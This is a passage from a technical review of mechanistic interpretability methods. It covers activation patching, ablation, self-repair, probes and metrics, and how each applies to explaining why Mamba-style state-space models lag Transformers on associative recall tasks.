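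They also did not run a matching experiment on a Transformer, so their interventions explain why two Mamba models fail but not directly why a Transformer succeeds. Bick and colleagues' finding that gather and aggregate heads divide the work of retrieval does not directly explain that success either, because it concerns where retrieval happens more than whether information about relevance is available in time. A Transformer has no selection gates to swap, but one could still train the same relevance probes on its digits. If relevance became readable just as late and the Transformer still answered correctly, the delay would harm only models that must select what to store as they read. If relevance became readable much earlier, Mamba's slow matching of names would be part of the reason it lags the Transformer.

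## What interventions on internals can and cannot prove

Experiments such as the gate swaps explain why particular models succeed or fail at recall. Explaining the gap between two architectures requires a longer chain of claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

### From one activation to a gap between architectures

The weakest claim is that an activation carries a piece of information. In the example A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, a probe might recover the C from the vector at the 3. To check that the probe hasn't fitted noise, an experimenter can train a second probe of the same kind on shuffled labels and compare the two on new inputs.

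To say that the model uses the activation is a stronger claim. A component is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings back the answer. Only an intervention can show either, and the result applies only to the trained model and the kind of input tested. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that patching supports no conclusions about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

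A claim about an architecture needs many trained models. In the AR experiment of Arora and colleagues, the best Mamba of width 32 gave the correct answer a likelihood of 74.4%. After they corrupted the key, restoring the key token at the second layer's input raised the likelihood to 70.9%, but restoring the query token raised it to only 3.4%. At width 64 the pattern reversed. Restoring the key token gave 5.8%, and restoring the query token gave a full recovery to 79.4%. Someone who had trained only the narrower model would have concluded that Mamba retrieves in its second layer, which is wrong for the best models at the other widths.

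Even if ten trained models all show the same mechanism, many other training runs could still lack it. If 74% of all training runs developed the mechanism, all ten runs in a random sample would show it about 5% of the time.

The claim that matters here is that a difference between two architectures causes the gap in their recall. To support it, an experimenter has to change that difference and see how much of the gap disappears:

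share of gap closed = (changed model − original model) / (Transformer − original model)

If the Transformer scores 0.95, the SSM 0.35 and the changed SSM 0.80, the change closes 0.45 of the 0.60 gap, or three quarters. The changed model needs the same memory, parameters and tuning as the original, because extra size alone could raise its score. When Bick and colleagues replaced Mamba heads with attention heads, they also added a KV-cache, so their result doesn't isolate the cause.

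An effect inside one architecture may not carry over to a comparison between two architectures. In a ten-run repeat of their experiment, Boesch and Wee found that RWKV-7's delta term raised recall on lists of 32 pairs from 0.382 to 0.702 when the cells had no short convolution. A Mamba-2 with the same state size, a diagonal model that kept its usual convolution, scored 0.849. The delta term explains the difference between the two versions of RWKV-7, but it doesn't determine how RWKV-7 compares with Mamba-2, and the result doesn't show that delta-rule models recall better than diagonal ones.

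### When restoring and corrupting disagree

Restoring patches an activation from the original run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient for the original behavior. Corrupting patches the corrupted run's activation into the original run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary for that behavior.

Suppose two internal routes carry the answer to the query token. The model gives the answer a probability of 1.0 when intact and 0.05 when both routes are corrupted. When only one route is corrupted, the probability depends on how the routes combine.

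| Routes | Intact | Both corrupted | One corrupted | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (either is enough) | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jointly required | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two numbers in each row have to be equal, because both operations leave the model with one intact route and one corrupted route. They can still suggest different conclusions, because corrupting starts with both routes intact and restoring starts with both corrupted. When the routes are redundant, corrupting one leaves the probability at 1.0, so that route looks unimportant, but restoring it raises the probability from 0.05 to 1.0, so it looks sufficient. When both routes are required, corrupting one makes the model lose the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

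An experimenter who only corrupts will therefore miss redundant components, while one who only restores will miss components that work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, matches the methods to these cases in the same way.

The order of the components also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting any of these parts breaks the completion. Restoring only the head's output doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output restores the completion, because the neuron received both words in the original run.

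The AR patches are limited for the same reason. When Arora and colleagues restore the value token's vector in an attention model, they also restore whatever the first layer put there, so the patch identifies a point the information passes through but not which parts of the model brought it there. They report only restorations for AR, so they don't test necessity directly. But in the attention model of width 256, restoring either the key token or the query token recovered almost nothing, which makes a redundant route through one of those tokens unlikely.

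Proposed causes of the recall gap can combine in two ways. Suppose a Mamba model fails to recall phone numbers because its gates open too late and its stored entries interfere with each other. If either problem is enough to cause the failure, repairing only the gates will leave the score unchanged, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the gates don't matter. If the model fails only when both problems are present, either repair will close the gap, and two research groups testing different repairs may each conclude that they have found the cause.

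### Unnatural activations and self-repair

Interventions can put a network in a state it never enters in normal use. Zero ablation and mean ablation can both do this, so the experiments in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) instead use values from a run on a different input.

The way the input is corrupted can cause the same trouble. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". One replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another ordinary sentence, and the other adds random noise to that token's vector.

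In GPT-2 small, a Transformer, a few heads normally attend to the name that should come next, with an average weight of 0.58. After the replacement, these heads behaved normally for the new sentence. After the noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that guides these. The recovery score, where 1 means full recovery, was 1.04 after the replacement and 0.49 after the noise. They treat this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

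Using values from real runs reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Yarden and colleagues transferred gate values from a marked prompt to an unmarked one, each layer combined those gates with write vectors from the unmarked prompt, a mixture that neither prompt produces. Replacing the digits' entire representations had a similar effect, which is reassuring.

Another weakness of ablation is that other components may take over the lost function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this in a 7-billion-parameter Transformer. In one example, they disabled the attention in layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and might have taught the model to compensate.

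*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair in Transformers of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the missing head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components replace about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that adds 2 to the right answer's score would appear to add only 0.6.

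A small effect after ablation is poor evidence that a component doesn't matter, because other components may compensate for its loss. When Bick and colleagues removed one important retrieval head from Llama, the model still found most dictionary values, and backup heads may be part of the reason. Compensation also complicates comparisons between architectures. If attention heads compensate for each other more than recurrent channels do, equal ablations will do more damage to the recurrent model even when both models rely equally on the disabled parts.

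One remedy is to measure a component's direct contribution too. McGrath and colleagues converted each layer's output directly into token scores, leaving out its influence on later layers. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as losing this direct contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests that other components compensate. Disabling the component and its suspected backup together can test this.

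### The corrupted input and the metric

Patching traces only the difference between two inputs, so the choice of corrupted input determines what an experimenter can find. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the heads that supply the next name. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of their methods found these heads.

In AR, changing the value instead of the key would weaken the test for induction. If an experimenter replaces the 3 with an 8 and then restores the vector at position 4 before the second layer, a model that uses induction will answer 3 again. A model whose second layer carries the C forward in its state and reads the next value will also answer 3. Changing the key distinguishes the two models, because the induction model is then repaired by restoring the vector at the value token, and the other model by restoring the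 vector at the key token.

The corrupted inputs in the AR experiment are also slightly unnatural, because they leave the query with no matching key, which never happens in training. Swapping two keys would avoid this. For example, turning A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C into A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C keeps the list normal and changes the correct answer from 3 to 9. The experimenter would have to patch both value tokens together, because patching only the 3 would leave two entries that match the query C.

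Such a swap would also allow a better metric, the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a specified wrong one. Zhang and Nanda recommend this metric and advise against measuring effects in probabilities. The same contribution to the raw score can change the probability a lot or very little, depending on where the model started. Adding 2 to the right answer's raw score raises its probability from 5% to 28%, but from 98% only to 99.7%.

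Measuring probabilities can also miss components that hurt performance. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important only if its effect was clearly larger than most, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One head known to work against the right answer did not meet this threshold, although they could detect it using the logit difference.

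Arora and colleagues measure effects in probabilities, and the corrupted likelihood of their widest Mamba is 4.9%. It cannot fall much further, so harmful components are hard to detect. This does not undermine their main finding, because a patch that restores the likelihood from 4.9% to 90.3% would look decisive on any reasonable metric.

Patching several layers at once also makes it harder to attribute an effect to any one layer. In a larger GPT-2 model, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching those layers one by one. Yarden and colleagues patched progressively longer runs of layers, starting from the first, so the gain they saw on adding a layer may depend on the layers already patched.

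### More than one explanation for one network

Patching only part of an activation can create a mechanism that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this follows from linear algebra.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in the original run and −1 in the corrupted run, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both runs, although setting it to 1 would make the model give the right answer. Copying the whole activation from the original run into the corrupted run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the output stays the same because the second number is still 0.

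Now suppose the experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707). This component is 0.707 in the original run and −0.707 in the corrupted run, so the patch adds 1.414 times the diagonal direction, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

After the patch, the second number is 1 and the model gives the right answer. The patch has switched on a pathway that was inactive in both runs, which makes it look as if the diagonal direction stores the answer.

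Makelov and colleagues don't reject partial patching. They describe a case in which further experiments confirmed that a direction was genuine, and they argue that the illusion is less likely in the vectors passed between layers. Replacing the whole activation is a useful check, because doing so removes the effect in this example. The same caution would apply to adding a relevance probe's direction to the digits' representations to test whether late relevance causes Mamba's failure. The altered representations would need to resemble those in marked prompts.

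Some sound interventions give results that fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning whether evidence from a network can single out one explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies causal abstraction. In this method, the experimenter matches each variable in a proposed algorithm to something in the network, then checks whether intervening there has the effects the algorithm predicts.

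If the match can be any function of the activations, passing the check proves nothing. With non-linear matches, interventions had the predicted effect more than 80% of the time even in untrained networks. But requiring simple matches assumes that networks store information in a simple form, which may be false.

A practical defence is to fix the match before looking at the results and to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. The AR patches already do the first, because they replace the whole vector at a token chosen in advance and fit nothing. An untrained model would give the right answer almost no probability with or without the patch. However, fixing the match doesn't settle what to call the mechanism. Arora and colleagues changed their verdict on Mamba from direct retrieval to induction after they patched inside the layer, partly because they also widened the definition of induction.

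Probes are the most permissive method because they don't test whether a model uses the information they decode. In the failed mLSTMs that Aquino-Michaels studied, for example, a probe could decode associations that the models did not retrieve. Probes are best used to decide where to intervene.

### Matching components across architectures

To compare two architectures, an experimenter has to decide which of their parts correspond. Removing 30 heads from a Transformer is not equivalent to removing 30 from Falcon-Mamba, because each Falcon-Mamba head is a single channel. Removing equal shares of the parameters or of the memory would be fairer, but the result could depend on which of these the experimenter chose to match.

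Replacing one layer's recurrent state just before the last token replaces everything that layer has stored about the input. The nearest equivalent in a Transformer, though not a close one, would be to replace that layer's entire KV-cache. Patching a single cached token is a much narrower change, so a larger effect from the state patch wouldn't show that recurrent memory matters more.

The vectors between layers avoid this difficulty, since all seven architectures in the AR comparison have one at every token. But they don't show what happens inside a layer, where Mamba does most of its computation. For components without a natural match, each architecture can serve as its own control. The experimenter removes the parts that seem to matter, then removes random parts of the same size, and compares the ratio of the two effects across architectures. This would show how concentrated retrieval is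 in each model, but not whether the mechanisms are the same.

### Whether internal measures predict new behaviour

To add something to benchmarks, mechanistic evaluations should predict behaviour that a model's accuracy doesn't already reveal. The results so far are mixed. On Associative Treecall, knowing whether a model used induction didn't help predict how well it would handle new pairs. Bick and colleagues had more success. They used ablation to rank a Transformer's heads, since its overall accuracy could not have shown which ones to keep, and hybrids that kept the highest-ranked heads retrieved better than hybrids that kept the same number of other heads.

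Longer inputs would be a good test. Gu and Dao's small Mamba kept its perfect recall on inputs far longer than those in training, while the Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy did not. Accuracy at the training length did not predict this difference.

Measuring a model's gates on short inputs might let an experimenter predict where its recall will fail on longer ones. Suppose that two models answer perfectly when the query comes 50 tokens after the key-value pair, but one retains 99% of a stored trace at each new token and the other retains 99.9%. After 50 tokens they still have 61% and 95% of the trace, which could be enough for both. After 1,000 tokens they have 0.004% and 37%. The experimenter could then test the prediction on longer inputs. It might still be wrong, because the gates may behave differently on inputs longer than any in training.

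None of the recall studies discussed so far made and tested such a forecast. A convincing test would take many models with equal accuracy at the training length, record the predictions before testing longer inputs, and check whether the internal measure predicts accuracy better than architecture and state size alone.

The Princeton senior thesis *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026) introduces 28 synthetic tasks that isolate retrieval, aggregation or combinations of abilities. The whole set runs in under one GPU-hour. According to the abstract, the tasks rank architectures in a way that correlates with how well they predict ordinary text, but the abstract doesn't include a figure for the strength of the correlation.

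The thesis also proposes a layer called Hydra (unrelated to the Hydra effect), which combines attention, Mamba and another kind of SSM side by side. In models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, Hydra matched or beat Transformers and hybrids that alternate layer types. This is encouraging for a benchmark that takes little compute, but one successful design doesn't show that bad designs would have scored poorly on it.

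The benchmark is "mechanistic" in the sense that each task targets one ability. The abstract describes no measurements of internal activations, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they would add information beyond task scores. Predicting text well is also a poor guide to recall, as the phone-book comparison of Mamba and Pythia showed. One could test whether internal measurements help by predicting the recall of new architectures from task scores alone, then checking whether adding the measurements improves the predictions.

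### What a comparison should report

A study that uses internal evidence to compare architectures should report at least the following.

- Several training runs per setting, with the number that succeeded and the mechanism found in each. In the experiments of Boesch and Wee, the first three runs suggested that fading reduced DeltaNet's recall by 0.32. After 20 runs the difference was 0.04, well within what chance would produce. When runs either succeed or fail outright, the success rate is more informative than the average.

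- Separate tuning for each architecture, with the range of learning rates tried. At the same learning rate, the official Mamba-2 scored 0.867 and Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution scored 0.967. After Boesch and Wee tuned both, the scores were 0.955 and 1.000, so more than half of the difference had come from the learning rate.

- Patches at several sites, including sites inside the sequence mixer, with the original, corrupted and patched scores for each. The key, value and query tokens are the minimum for AR.

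- Both directions of patching, with enough combinations of components to tell redundant routes from jointly required ones. Yarden and colleagues swapped gate values both ways between marked and unmarked prompts, and other studies could copy this design.

- A rebinding control, which checks that the model reads the pairs in its input. If A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C becomes A 9 C 1 F 2 D 3 C, a model that does so will answer 1, while one that favours the 3 for some other reason will still answer 3. Boesch and Wee's matched Mamba-2 passed this check, giving the old value only 4.2% of the time. In ordinary text the control matters even more, because a pretrained model may know the answer without reading the passage.
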